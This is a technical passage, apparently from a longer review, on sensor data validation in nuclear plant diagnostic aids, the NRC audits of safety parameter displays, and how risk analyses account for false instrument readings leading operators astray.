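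Both approaches depend on correct expectations. Scarl's argument relies on an accurate model of how the equipment should behave. If the model is inaccurate, a healthy sensor can look faulty, as one did at the MIT reactor when engineers opened a port that the model did not include.

### The circularity objection

A reading that contradicts a diagnosis may come from a faulty sensor, or it may be the only evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. If a program discounts the reading because it conflicts with the diagnosis, its reasoning is circular.

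The vessel example shows how easily this could happen. Chandrasekaran and Punch conclude that the relief system and the pressure sensor have both failed. But perhaps the temperature sensor and the relief valve's indication are wrong, and the vessel is fine. This explanation also needs only two faults, if a single cause such as a damaged cable accounts for the valve's false indication. The program would then have rejected a normal, correct pressure reading in favor of two false readings.

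Chandrasekaran and Punch proposed that the program investigate an unexpected reading further rather than reject it for that reason alone. How much protection this gives depends on what the program does with the reading afterward.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the other evidence favors a relief system failure by 10 to 1, and the pressure sensor is wrong 1 percent of the time. The pressure should be high if the relief system has failed and normal if it hasn't, and the sensor indicates normal.

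| How the program treats the reading | Odds of a relief system failure |
|---|---|
| Counts it, allowing for a 1 percent error rate | About 10 to 1 against |
| Ignores it | 10 to 1 in favor |
| Changes it to "high" and counts that as evidence | 990 to 1 in favor |

Ignoring the reading reverses the conclusion, and replacing it makes the wrong conclusion look almost certain. But if the other evidence had favored a relief system failure by 10,000 to 1, the odds would still be about 100 to 1 after counting the normal reading, and it would be reasonable to blame the sensor. Expectation-based validation can therefore be sound when there is enough independent evidence, but a score from −3 to +3 does not show how much there is.

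Hashemi and colleagues considered both ignoring a faulty reading and replacing it with a validated value. They argued that the two methods must lead to the same diagnosis because a real plant can be in only one state, and they chose replacement because it was easier to program. But the program may not have identified that state. Replacement can also count the same evidence twice. For example, the program might use the suppression pool's temperature to change the relief valve signal to "open," then treat the signal and the temperature as separate evidence of an open valve, even though the changed signal adds no new information.

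A later version of the program made this problem worse. It changed a questionable reading to match the expected pattern and ran the diagnosis again, repeating this until it had reached a conclusion and all the data appeared correct (Hajek, Miller and colleagues, 1988, *A Generic Task Approach to a Real Time Nuclear Power Plant Fault*).

In their example, a valve opens by mistake and diverts some of the feedwater, the water that pumps send to the reactor. The controller that should compensate also fails, so the water level in the reactor falls. To test the validation, they assumed that the flow sensor on the diverted line had failed as well.

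The program gave the open valve a score of 3*. Either the flow sensor or a tank level sensor could have caused the asterisk. The program changed the flow reading because it worked through the table from top to bottom. It then reached the same diagnosis without an asterisk.

The diagnosis was correct, but the second run did not confirm it. The program had replaced the conflicting reading with one that fitted the diagnosis, so the conflict was bound to disappear. If the valve had really been closed and the flow sensor correct, the same readings would have led the program to make the same change, and it would again have found no conflict.

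The change could also affect two other programs that used the same database, one that monitored for abnormal conditions and one that guided operators through procedures. Hajek and colleagues limited the danger by giving emergency procedures priority over the diagnosis. The plant's symptoms triggered these procedures, so operators did not have to wait for the diagnostic program to identify the fault. But this protection could fail if the diagnostic program overwrote a reading that would have triggered a procedure. Keeping the original reading alongside the corrected one would avoid that.

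Scarl recommended leaving missing data out of the tests instead of filling them in. The program may then be unable to rule out some incorrect explanations, but it won't reject the correct one because of an invented value. Operators would get a longer list of possible faults, which is less convenient but reflects the available data more accurately.

### Can one suspect clear another?

To avoid circular reasoning, Hashemi and colleagues barred the program from validating one suspicious sensor with another. In the valve example, the relief valve light and the isolation valve light were both on the suspicious list, so neither could be used to validate the other. The program had to rely on steam flow, pool temperature and other readings that were not under suspicion.

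The safeguard works only if the bad readings are on the list. The program lists a reading only when it contradicts a malfunction being considered, so it can miss a false reading that happens to fit. If the pool's temperature sensors had also failed and were stuck at their normal values, they would have agreed with the false relief valve light, and the program could have used them to conclude that the light was correct.

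One bad sensor can also make healthy ones look faulty, which is another case of spillover. *A Probabilistic Model for Sensor Validation* (Ibargüengoytia, Sucar and Vadera, 1996) illustrates this with four measurements from a gas turbine: power output, temperature, pressure and fuel supply. The program it describes predicts each measurement from those most closely related to it. Temperature helps to predict both power and fuel, so if the temperature sensor fails, all three measurements appear wrong.

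Their solution is to test all the sensors before blaming any of them. The program then compares the full set of apparent faults with the set that each sensor would cause if it failed alone:

| Sensor that has failed | Sensors that appear to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Power | Power, temperature, pressure |
| Temperature | Temperature, power, fuel |
| Pressure | Pressure, power |
| Fuel | Fuel, temperature |

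If power, temperature and fuel all appear to be wrong, a failed temperature sensor is the only single fault that explains the pattern. Comparing complete patterns is a better way to choose between possible causes than taking the first one in a table, which is what Hajek and colleagues' program did.

The method cannot always identify every faulty sensor. If the temperature and fuel sensors both failed, the same three measurements would appear wrong, so the program could not tell whether the fuel sensor was healthy. Ibargüengoytia and colleagues proved that this ambiguity occurs whenever one sensor's pattern lies entirely within another's. Their method also assumes that a faulty sensor always produces a detectable error in its own reading and in the checks on every sensor related to it, but a small error might produce only part of that pattern.

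### Does comparing unlike sensors solve shared failures?

Hashemi and colleagues overstated their case when they claimed that common-cause failures and instrument drift were "no longer problems" because their program compared different kinds of sensors. Comparing a pool's temperature with a valve's position helps if the fault affects only the valve's indicator. But different kinds of instruments can share a power supply, as they did at Crystal River, or a water-filled pipe, as the pressure and level gauges did at Fukushima Daiichi.

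Chandrasekaran and Punch, working at the same university in the same year, were more cautious. They wrote that using different types of sensor reduces "some kinds" of common faults, but that such faults still happen, especially during severe malfunctions. Operators most need a diagnostic aid during such malfunctions.

To guard against shared failures, a program needs information about what its sensors have in common. If the steam flow and reactor pressure instruments used the same power supply, for instance, their agreement would be weaker evidence that the isolation valves had closed. The Ohio State safeguard kept sensors on the suspicious list apart but did not group them by power supply or pipe. A model like the one in LES could include a power supply as another component that might fail, if the engineers thought to add it.

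The broad categories in the Ohio State tables, such as "normal," "high" and "increasing," also weaken the claim about drift. A slowly drifting reading would stay in the same category until it crossed a boundary, so the program would not flag it before then. The numerical comparisons of redundant sensors could detect a much smaller error.

### How strong is the evidence?

The Ohio State evidence comes from a few examples. Chandrasekaran and Punch reported that the team had encoded "a number of scenarios" with conflicting data for the reactor and was adding more. Hashemi and colleagues described one accident in detail. These examples show that the method can find a false reading when the engineers have anticipated the conflict, but they don't show how often it would reject a true one.

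Hajek and colleagues moved on to the Perry plant's training simulator, a more realistic source of data. They ran simulated faults, looked for readings that identified each one, and programmed these into the tables as expectations. They then ran the program to refine the expectations and develop the tables for detecting ambiguous sensor data. Good results on the same simulated faults would therefore be weak evidence of how well the program handles faults it had not seen. A stronger test would use new accidents with surprising readings, some true and some false, and count how often the program rejected each kind.

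The project eventually connected its complete advisory system to the simulator in real time. According to its final report, *Installation and evaluation of a nuclear power plant Operator Advisor*, the long-term goal was for the system to direct operators in all plant operations. That would have required considerable testing and extensive verification and validation, which the report described as beyond the scope of the feasibility project.

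## How well did installed control-room displays check their data?

The Ohio State advisor was a feasibility project, but every US nuclear plant had to install a safety parameter display system (SPDS). The NRC began auditing these displays in 1985, and its audits show that many utilities checked signals poorly in operating plants. In *A Status Report Regarding Industry Implementation of Safety Parameter Display Systems*, Lapinsky, Eckenrode and colleagues (1989) reviewed the displays at 57 reactor units for the NRC. They judged only 12 to be adequately reliable and found that nine displayed wrong information.

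### What the displays had to do

The main purpose of an SPDS was to help operators determine quickly whether the plant was safe, especially early in an accident. It had to cover five safety functions:

- control of the nuclear reaction
- cooling of the core and removal of its heat
- integrity of the reactor's cooling system
- control of radioactivity
- conditions in the containment building

The display also had to be concise, reliable, always on view and easy to reach from the operators' positions. According to the NRC's *Task Action Plan Item I.D.2* (1989), the agency kept the requirements conceptual to give utilities flexibility, and even a relatively simple display could meet them. Utilities therefore had a lot of freedom in how they checked their data.

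The staff judged a display's reliability by how often it was working and whether its values were right. Auditors reviewed downtime records, interviewed operators, and compared the displayed values with gauges on the control boards.

A display could be running almost all the time and still show bad data. In October 1986, an NRC team that included the contractor SAIC visited Kewaunee, a plant in Wisconsin. SAIC's *Post-Implementation Audit Report for Wisconsin Public Service Corporation's Kewaunee Nuclear Power Plant* (1987) gives the computer's downtime as 157 hours in two years, or about 1 percent. That figure leaves out interruptions of less than an hour, which happened at least several times a week. Three half-hour interruptions a week would raise the downtime to about 2 percent. During the visit, with the reactor at full power, the display showed a water level of zero in the reactor vessel.

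### Six plants in 1985

The NRC's first survey covered six plants, chosen to represent the main types of reactor and display. Orders or license conditions required five of them to have a working display, and all five had declared theirs operational. NRC's *Safety Parameter Display System Malfunctions* (1986) reports that two of the five displays were not operational.

Three of the six plants had serious problems with the availability of their display systems. Some systems had broken down, and others produced such poor data that operators avoided them, "justifiably" in the staff's view. The plants kept no performance logs, so the staff had to rely on users and technicians, one of whom said, "The system has never run for twenty-four hours straight without a failure."

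At half the plants, the staff found invalid data and alarms that could mislead people. They were most concerned about plants that sent the same data to emergency centers outside the control room, where workers could not look at a panel gauge.

Most of these errors came from poor software maintenance. Plants had changed alarm limits without updating them in the display, or had not routinely checked the display's calibration. At one plant, programmers were still debugging the software while the control room and emergency centers were supposedly using it. Comparing redundant sensors would not have corrected an outdated alarm limit, because the sensors could all be reading correctly.

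### An average with one bad reading

Other errors came from the way the displays handled their signals. Some did not validate them at all, and some averaged readings without checking them first. Lapinsky and colleagues give the example of three pressure sensors, one of which has failed high. If the true pressure is P and the failed sensor reads F, the display shows:

displayed pressure = (F + 2P) / 3

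The displayed value is too high by (F − P)/3, so the error grows as the true pressure falls. The displayed value falls only 2 psi for every 3 psi drop in true pressure. According to the review, the true pressure would have to fall below 1,100 psi before the display indicated a problem.

Suppose, for illustration, that the failed sensor is stuck at 3,000 psi:

| True pressure | Displayed pressure | Error |
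|---|---|---|
| 2,250 psi | 2,500 psi | 250 psi |
| 1,540 psi | 2,027 psi | 487 psi |
| 1,100 psi | 1,733 psi | 633 psi |

The middle row matters most for an accident like the one at Three Mile Island. Water at 600°F boils at about 1,540 psi. If a program used the displayed 2,027 psi to calculate how close the water was to boiling, it would show a margin of nearly 40°F when there was none.

Kewaunee's display could have made this kind of mistake even though its validation program worked. When the program received readings from several identical sensors separately, it rejected questionable ones as long as at least two sensors remained, and it highlighted the bad data. But the plant's main computer sometimes averaged the readings first and sent only the result. That computer checked whether each sensor's voltage was within the allowable range but did not compare the sensors with each other.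 The validation program then treated the average as a reading from a single sensor, and SAIC pointed out that the program could not detect whether the average included a faulty reading.

### Rejecting the bad reading first

The remedy that the NRC staff accepted has four steps:

1. Reject any reading outside the instrument's plausible range.
2. Average the remaining readings and compare each one with the average.
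3. Reject readings that are too far from it.
4. Average the rest again and display the result.

If the sensors read 2,250, 2,246 and 3,000 psi, and 3,000 psi is the top of the scale, a range check that treats the end of the scale as invalid removes the third reading immediately. The other two average 2,248 psi.

The comparison is harder when a sensor fails partway up its scale, because the bad reading also distorts the average. With three sensors, a reading that is wrong by d moves the average by d/3, so the two healthy sensors appear to be wrong by d/3 and the faulty one by only 2d/3. The table shows what happens if the first two readings are still 2,250 and 2,246 psi and the program rejects any reading more than 150 psi from the average.

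| Third reading | First average | Distance of each reading from the average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,450 psi | 2,315 psi | 65, 69 and 135 psi | Accepts all three and displays 2,315 psi |
| 2,650 psi | 2,382 psi | 132, 136 and 268 psi | Rejects the third and displays 2,248 psi |
| 2,800 psi | 2,432 psi | 182, 186 and 368 psi | Rejects all three |

The check works for the middle-sized error but not for the largest one, which shifts the average so far that the healthy sensors fail the check too. With a limit of 150 psi, it isolates the faulty sensor only if the error is between about 225 and 450 psi. A tighter limit catches smaller errors but also makes the program reject all three readings at a smaller error.

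The range check should therefore come first, because it removes the extreme readings that would distort the average most. Among the remaining readings, the program can reject only the one farthest from the average and then recalculate. In the last row, that would remove the 2,800 psi reading and leave two sensors that agree. The program could also compare each reading with the middle one, which a single bad sensor can't move far, or compare the sensors in pairs, as the parity-space programs did. With only two sensors, none of these changes can show which one is wrong.

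### Highest values and mismatched instruments

Some displays showed the highest of a group of readings. This is a cautious choice for the temperature of the water leaving the core, because an average could hide a hot spot. But Lapinsky and colleagues found that a single failed thermocouple could determine the displayed value. If 49 thermocouples read 600°F and one fails and reads 2,000°F, the average rises to only 628°F, but a display of the highest reading shows 2,000°F.

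The risk grows with the number of sensors. If each of 50 thermocouples has a 1 percent chance of having failed high, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one has. A program that displays the highest value therefore has to check each thermocouple before choosing the highest reading, for example by comparing it with its neighbors. It also can't reject a high reading just for being unusual, because a blockage in one part of the core could cause a real high reading.

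Averaging can also go wrong when every instrument is working. Some displays averaged level instruments calibrated for different conditions. At a reactor's normal operating pressure, boiling water is about 60 percent as dense as cold water. Suppose a tank is 60 percent full of this hot water. If we ignore the steam above the water, an instrument calibrated for hot water would read 60 percent, while one calibrated for cold water would read about 36 percent. Their average would be about 48 percent, 12 percentage points below the actual level.

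Comparing the readings would reveal this mismatch but wrongly suggest that one instrument had failed. The program should instead use the instrument calibrated for the current temperature, or correct both readings for water density before comparing them.

The review also found false alarms from zero drift, a gradual change in an instrument's reading when the true value is zero. For instance, a flow meter might show a small flow through a pipe whose pump is off, which can trigger an alarm if the limit is just above zero. Technicians can recalibrate the instrument, engineers can set the limit far enough from zero to allow for normal drift, and the program can check whether the pump is running.

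### Marking doubtful values

A program that detects a bad reading also has to alert the operator. It can do this with a quality tag, a mark displayed with a value that shows whether the value is validated, suspect, failed or entered by hand. Lapinsky and colleagues found displays that did not indicate when someone had entered a value manually. Such a value may be the best estimate available while a sensor is out of service, but it stays the same when plant conditions change. An operator who doesn't know it was entered by hand could take the constant number as evidence that conditions are stable.

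Other displays used the same color for "invalid" and "out of limits." An operator should look for another source of information when a reading is invalid, but a valid reading outside its limits may mean that the plant needs immediate action.

The tag also has to make sense to operators. At Kewaunee, the auditors asked operators what the label "FAIL" meant, and none was certain. The auditors then described a screen on which one of two backup feedwater lines showed a flow of zero and the other showed "FAIL." Only one operator was sure whether the zero was a valid reading.

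The McGuire plant in North Carolina and the Catawba plant in South Carolina shared a clearer system. SAIC's *Technical Evaluation Report on Duke Power Company's McGuire and Catawba Nuclear Stations* (1987) describes a row of colored blocks, one for each of six safety functions. Green meant normal, while yellow, orange and red marked increasingly serious problems. If an invalid input prevented the computer from assessing a function, that function's block turned magenta. More detailed screens used different symbols for an input that was out of service, outside its range, locked out or affected by a blown fuse.

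In this design, doubt about a single input carried over to the conclusion that depended on it. Kewaunee's averages could lose that information, because an average of two good readings and one bad one looked the same as an average of three good ones.

The auditors found the yellow and green on McGuire's display hard to tell apart. The colored blocks updated every five seconds, but the detailed screen that explained them showed conditions when the operator opened it and did not refresh automatically. During a fast-changing accident, the explanation could therefore be out of date even if every value on it had been valid.

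### Method or maintenance?

At Kewaunee, better comparisons between sensors would have solved only some of the problems:

| Problem | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The display could include a faulty sensor in an average | The program checked the data after the main computer had averaged them | Check each sensor before averaging |
| The reactor vessel's water level read zero at full power | Apparently, a software change left the reading active while the reactor's pumps were running | Test the display after software changes |
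| A box stayed red because of high containment pressure | The reading was correct, but the limit appeared to be too low | Correct the limit |
| Test signals appeared as plant data | Operators did not know how to block them | Train operators and mark signals under test |

Another reading showed a flow of −320 gallons a minute in the system that cools the reactor after shutdown, although its pumps were off and the true flow was zero. The auditors did not identify the cause. Comparing the reading with the pumps' status would have revealed the error, whether it came from the sensor or the software.

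The plant had tested parts of the system, but not the whole path from a signal at the sensor to the number on the screen. Engineers compared the new computer's values with the old computer's, and separate tests showed that the display processed artificial values correctly. When technicians calibrated a sensor, they checked the main computer's display but not the SPDS.

At McGuire, technicians did check the whole path every month. After each automatic reactor shutdown, engineers also reviewed how the display had behaved. The display's validation method was fairly simple. The computer ran at least a range check on every input and further checks on values calculated from several inputs, such as rejecting a reading too far from the average. SAIC considered this among the most sophisticated validation in use on these displays, which suggests that little of the research on physical models and Kalman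 filters had reached them by 1987.

In a spot check, the auditors found no differences between McGuire's display and its control boards. According to plant records, the computer was available more than 99 percent of the time. Kewaunee's computer had similar availability, and its validation program also rejected outliers, so neither availability nor the comparison method explains the large difference in data quality. Maintenance is a more likely explanation, although the plants also used different software and averaged signals differently.

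### Why operators stopped looking

In the 1985 survey, some operators told the NRC that they did not trust the display and would not use it under any circumstances. The problem seemed worse where operators had little say in the design. Lapinsky and colleagues also found operators who ignored their displays, and some who had instructions to switch them off.

It is reasonable for operators to ignore a display that is often wrong, but they may then miss a correct warning. At Kewaunee, the display consistently showed the vessel's water level as zero, in red, at full power, and the operators disregarded it. The display would have looked the same if the reactor had really lost its water. Kewaunee had an instrument to measure this level, which the crew at Three Mile Island had lacked.

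The operators at Kewaunee could not explain the display's wrong indications and said that most had lasted for many months. They told the auditors that the display was "useful," but they seemed to have little day-to-day use for it apart from watching steam generator levels during startup. Nobody was assigned to monitor it in an emergency. The auditors concluded that its only purpose was to address an NRC requirement, which it did "inadequately."

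At McGuire, staff could take an invalid input out of service in about five to ten minutes, compared with more than a year at some plants. The auditors saw this as a major reason operators accepted the display. The six operators and technical advisers they interviewed had no complaints about misleading data, and remembered unexpected outages only two or three times a year, each lasting a few minutes.

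McGuire's operators had other reasons to use the display. It matched their written emergency procedures exactly, and most of those interviewed had recently practiced with it on a simulator. Its designers had also worked to prevent false alarms during normal startups and shutdowns. These advantages make it hard to tell how much of the operators' trust came from accurate data.

Kewaunee's original software included a diagnostic aid, the Accident Identification and Display System, meant to help operators recognize four types of accident. The plant removed the aid's main display from the control room but left the keys that opened its supporting screens. The auditors warned that these screens could mislead operators because the plant no longer treated them as part of the working system.

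### What improved after the reviews

By 1988, the NRC had carried out about 50 audits of safety parameter displays. *Safety parameter display systems*, a ten-year review later published in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, reports that about 70 percent of the displays that utilities had declared operational failed at least one basic requirement. The audits found no serious safety concerns. Operators still had the gauges on their control boards, so a faulty display did not leave them without instruments.

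A display could fail because it lacked a required measurement or because operators had no procedures for using it, so the 70 percent figure may include displays that showed good data. Even McGuire's well-run system failed in 1987 because its main screen did not cover radioactivity or show whether the containment building's valves had closed.

In April 1989, the NRC gave plants 90 days to certify that their displays met the requirements, commit to fixing them, or explain why they could do neither. It excused 12 units whose displays it had found fully satisfactory. These included Millstone 3, which had installed parity-space validation, and both units at McGuire, Catawba, Hatch and Susquehanna. An industry memo filed with the 1985 survey's results names Hatch and Susquehanna among the six plants surveyed.

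The replies also showed more problems. Taylor (1990), in *Implementation of the TMI Action Plan*, told the NRC's commissioners that the staff had reopened the issue at 18 units previously reported as complete. The staff were satisfied with the corrections the utilities had promised and the dates they had set. Kewaunee, which had put its display into service in April 1985, now expected to finish the work at the end of 1991.

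V.C. Summer, a plant in South Carolina, had replaced its display's hardware and software by December 1990. SCE&G's *Safety Parameter Display System* (1990), a letter from the plant's operator, says the new system fully complied with the requirements. Such letters show that utilities were spending money on the problem, but they are weaker evidence of accurate data than the spot check at McGuire, where auditors compared the screen with the control boards.

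## How can a risk analysis count an aid that receives bad data?

The NRC's auditors found bad data on displays but did not estimate how much it added to the risk of an accident. Analysts estimate such risks with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the combinations of failures that could damage the core and work out how likely each combination is. They often use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. The tree also includes operators' mistakes, each with a human error probability.

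Bad data adds to the risk only if it changes what the plant or its operators do. To include a diagnostic aid in the analysis, an analyst therefore has to trace each validation failure from the sensor reading through the aid's advice to the operator's action.

### From a bad reading to a wrong action

| Validation failure | Effect on the aid's advice | What the operator may do |
|---|---|---|
| The program accepts a bad reading | The aid diagnoses a fault that fits the false value | Follow the wrong procedure, or turn off equipment the plant needs |
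| The program rejects a good reading | The aid loses evidence, so its diagnosis is vague, late or wrong | Lose time looking for the information elsewhere |
| The program blames the wrong sensor | The aid loses a good reading and keeps the bad one | Trust the false value more, because the display marks it as validated |
| The program replaces a bad reading with a wrong estimate | The aid uses a false value that no longer conflicts with anything | Assume that the program has dealt with the problem |
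| The program treats a real plant fault as a sensor fault | The aid reports a broken instrument instead of an accident | Call a technician and leave the plant fault alone |

Risk analysts divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which operators fail to take a necessary action, and errors of commission, in which they take a harmful one.

An event at Crystal River Unit 3 on December 8, 1991, shows how a false indication can lead to an error of commission. NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for a Technique for Human Event Analysis* (2000) describes how a pressurizer spray valve stuck open during startup while its indicator showed it closed. The pressure fell, and the operators blamed an unexplained cooling of the reactor water. They withdrew control rods to raise the power, expecting the warmer water to expand into the pressurizer and restore the pressure.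 The pressure kept falling, and the reactor shut down. An aid that accepted the valve indication could have ruled out the open valve for the same reason.

People also dismiss warnings that may be real. *Command and Control*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, describes an incident at the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire. One instrument indicated that the plant had violated a safety limit, and another indicated that it hadn't. The operators believed the second, "more out of convenience than conservatism." At Three Mile Island, according to an appendix to the NRC guidelines, operators overlooked signs of core damage in readings from thermocouples inside the core. A validation program that rejects readings because they look implausible could also discard real warnings.

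### A worked example

Suppose an aid receives bad inputs in 10 percent of accidents and misdiagnoses 80 percent of those. Bad inputs then cause wrong advice in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent, of accidents. A validator that catches 90 percent of the bad inputs reduces this to 0.8 percent. All figures in this example are invented.

That tenfold improvement assumes that the validator can detect every kind of fault equally well. If a fifth of the faults are shared ones that it cannot see, the calculation becomes:

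0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) × 0.8 = 2.24 percent

The shared faults account for 1.6 percentage points of this, so even a validator that caught every other fault would leave wrong advice in 1.6 percent of accidents. Halving the proportion of shared faults, while still catching only 90 percent of the others, would reduce the figure to 1.52 percent. In this example, moving one sensor to a separate power supply might do more good than improving the software.

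The calculation also assumes that the validator does no harm. Suppose instead that it rejects a good reading in 5 percent of the accidents with healthy inputs, sometimes because it mistakes a real plant fault for a sensor fault, and that the aid gives wrong or useless advice in 40 percent of the accidents with such rejections. Suppose also that, when the validator detects a bad input, it identifies the wrong sensor as faulty or substitutes a wrong value 5 percent of the time, and that the aid then misdiagnoses 80 percent of those accidents.

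| Cause of wrong or useless advice | Calculation | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault that the validator cannot see | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 | 1.60% |
| Other fault that it misses | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 | 0.64% |
| Wrong sensor blamed or wrong value substituted | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 | 0.29% |
| Good reading rejected | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.4 | 1.80% |
| Total | | 4.33% |

False rejections are now the largest item because most accidents in the example have healthy inputs. If tighter checks caught 95 percent of the visible faults but doubled false rejections to 10 percent, the total would rise to about 5.8 percent. At the original settings, the validator is better than having no validator as long as it rejects good readings in fewer than about 15 percent of accidents with healthy inputs.

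This comparison assumes that useless advice is as bad as wrong advice. An analyst could count them separately, since an operator who gets no diagnosis can still follow the emergency procedures. The false rejection rate should be based on accident conditions. A rate measured during normal operation may be too low, because a model that fits the plant in steady operation may fit it poorly in an accident.

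### When the operator reads the same transmitter

Wrong advice may do no harm if the operator recognizes it. Suppose operators misjudge 5 percent of accidents when their instruments are working. An analyst might multiply this by the 2.24 percent from the example and conclude that the aid and the operator would both be wrong in about 0.11 percent of accidents.

That multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. The correct formula is:

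P(both wrong) = P(aid wrong) × P(operator wrong, given that the aid is wrong)

In this part of the example, the aid is wrong because of a bad reading. If the same transmitter supplies the panel gauge, the operator sees the bad reading too. If operators misjudge half of these accidents, the aid and the operator will both be wrong in 1.12 percent of accidents (0.0224 × 0.5), or about one in 90, which is ten times the first estimate.

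The advice can make the operator more likely to be wrong. An operator who sees a low level on the gauge and then reads a diagnosis that fits it may take the diagnosis as confirmation, although both depend on the same transmitter. A second operator who reads the same gauge adds little protection. A measurement that does not depend on that transmitter would be a better check, as long as the operator knows to look at it.

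### What analysts did in the 1980s

In the 1980s, engineers discussed bad inputs as a threat to diagnosis but seldom estimated how often they would lead operators to the wrong action. In 1987, Hashemi and colleagues warned that an undetected faulty instrument line made operators' reasoning harder and that common-cause failures could get past the standard checks, but they gave no probability for either problem.

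For decades, analysts used human error figures from a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann. The handbook gives the chance that an operator misreads an analog indicator as 0.003 for a skilled operator in easy conditions and 0.03 for a novice under a heavy, changing workload. These figures don't cover an operator who correctly reads a false value, so the risk from the false value needs a separate entry in the fault tree.

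The NRC guidelines of 2000 later gave the clearest statement that this entry was usually missing. Some risk assessments had counted instrument failures that stopped automatic equipment from starting, but there had been "very little consideration" of how instrument faults would affect operators' understanding of the plant. This is a judgment made in hindsight, not a count of 1980s studies. Some developers had already recognized their methods' limits. In 1982, the operator action tree's developers called it an interim tool until better models of operators' thinking became available.

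### Counting the situation as well as the error

The 2000 guidelines set out a method called ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis). Earlier methods mainly asked how often operators would make a random error in a typical accident. ATHEANA analysts look for an "error-forcing context," a combination of plant conditions and other influences, such as training or procedures, that makes an error very likely. They then estimate how often that combination would occur:

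P(error) = sum over contexts of P(context) × P(error in that context)

For example, if a misleading level reading occurs in 1 percent of accidents and causes an operator error half the time, it leads to that error in 0.5 percent of accidents. If operators otherwise make the same error in 0.1 percent of accidents, the misleading reading accounts for most of the risk.

To find these contexts, analysts start with a typical accident and look for ways the real one could differ. They check how a false or unexpected indication would affect each decision in the procedures, and whether a fault in a support system, such as a power supply, could look like several unrelated failures. They also consider the operators' habits. The guidelines warn that operators learn to mistrust instruments that fail repeatedly and come to rely on substitutes when an instrument stays out of service for a long time. The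 substitutes may not be reliable in an accident. The Kewaunee operators who disregarded a false water level for months were in this position.

ATHEANA is better at finding such situations than at assigning numbers to them. In 1999, an NRC advisory committee wrote that the qualitative part was at an advanced stage but that the quantitative part "still needs significant development." The method was designed around operators and their instruments, so to include a diagnostic aid, an analyst could treat its wrong advice as part of the context, alongside the false reading that caused it.

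### False readings during a fire

Fire risk analysts have a more specific procedure, because a fire that burns through instrument cables can create false readings and alarms. The *EPRI/NRC-RES Fire Human Reliability Analysis Guidelines* (2012) tell analysts to find each step in the alarm and emergency procedures at which a false indication could lead operators to make the plant's condition worse. Analysts then set the probability that operators will take the harmful action at 1.0, unless they can justify a lower figure. They can separately count the chance that the operators later correct the mistake.

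The guidelines let analysts leave out many of these actions. They can drop an action if it would take false readings on several redundant channels or on several different quantities, or if the procedure includes a check that would still work during the fire. Three of the guidelines' examples show the effect:

| False indication | Harmful response | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High containment pressure, shown by four indicators and a recorder | Start emergency injection, which could overfill the pressurizer and open a relief valve | Can leave out |
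| Reactor pressure above 275 psi, shown by two indicators | Stop the low-pressure injection pumps, which could end core cooling | Can leave out |
| A single alarm for a tripped cooling-water pump | Lock out a healthy pump | Keep, with a probability of 1.0 |

The second example has the most serious consequence, yet analysts can leave it out because there are two indicators. Leaving it out is reasonable if the indicators' cables take different routes. But one fire could affect both cables if they pass through the burning room, and according to the guidelines, several false readings on redundant channels may mislead operators.

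A diagnostic aid could also weaken the reasons for leaving actions out of the analysis. Operators are trained to respond mainly to the indications named in their procedures during the early part of an emergency, and they may ignore other alarms until the plant is stable. An aid that uses every signal might base its diagnosis on an alarm the operators would have ignored, so an analyst would have to repeat the search with the aid's inputs.

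Using the default probability of 1.0 in the worked example would mean assuming that the aid misdiagnoses every accident in which a bad input goes undetected. The figure would rise from 2.24 to 2.8 percent. This small difference suggests that the 80 percent estimate matters less in this example than the proportion of shared faults.

### When sensors and automation fail together

Korean researchers Kang, Eom and colleagues quantified the link between sensors, automatic systems and operators in *Condition-based Human Reliability Assessment for Digitalized Control Room* (2005). They studied plants in which one digital system both starts safety equipment and produces the related alarms. If that system fails, operators have to start the equipment by hand without the alarms that would normally prompt them. If the sensors fail, the operators lose the indications as well. Conventional analyses had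 used an operator error probability that assumed normal alarms and indications.

One of their examples was the signal that starts the auxiliary feedwater, a backup supply to the steam generators. Four sensors measure the water level, and the system starts if two of them indicate that it is too low. Each sensor had a 1 percent chance of having failed. To allow for shared failures, Kang and colleagues assumed that 5 percent of failures would affect a second sensor, that half of those would affect a third, and that 90 percent of those would affect all four:

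0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.000225

That is about one in 4,400. By comparison, they put the chance that the automatic system itself would fail at one in a million.

The 1 percent figure assumed that a failed sensor could go unnoticed for a year between maintenance checks. Kang and colleagues noted that if the plant could detect more than 99 percent of sensor failures, they would matter about as much as failures of the automatic system. Signal validation that compares the four sensors with each other could miss all four failing together, which accounted for almost 90 percent of the probability of losing the signal through sensor failures.

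Their condition-based method fits this into an ordinary fault tree:

1. Build the tree with a single event for the operator's failure to start the equipment by hand.
2. Find the smallest combinations of failures that would prevent the equipment from starting.
3. In each combination, replace the general operator error with one that reflects which sensors and automatic systems have failed.

To estimate the new error probabilities, they assumed that operators would spend much of the available time looking for missing information. If the automatic system was down but the indications still worked, 30 percent of the normal diagnosis time would remain. If the indications were down too, 10 percent would remain. They then used a standard curve that relates the available time to the chance of a wrong diagnosis.

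| Safety signal | Failure probability, conventional method | Failure probability, condition-based method | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary feedwater | 2.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | About 49 times |
| Reactor shutdown after a small leak | 2.51 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ | About 89 times |

The shutdown signal was much more reliable because any of three different quantities could trigger it. Losing all three sets of sensors was so unlikely that nearly all the risk came from the automatic system failing while the sensors still worked. For this signal, a single operator error probability that allowed for the missing alarms gave almost the same answer as the full method. The feedwater signal needed the full method because its risk came from more than one condition.

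In a separate calculation, Kang and colleagues raised the operator error probabilities for four signals that each depended on a single quantity. The estimated frequency of core damage rose by about 3 to 7 percent, from 7.76 × 10⁻⁶ a year to between 8.00 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.32 × 10⁻⁶. The increase was modest because many other failures contribute to core damage. It may be an underestimate because they left the error probabilities for the other signals at their conventional values, which they called optimistic.

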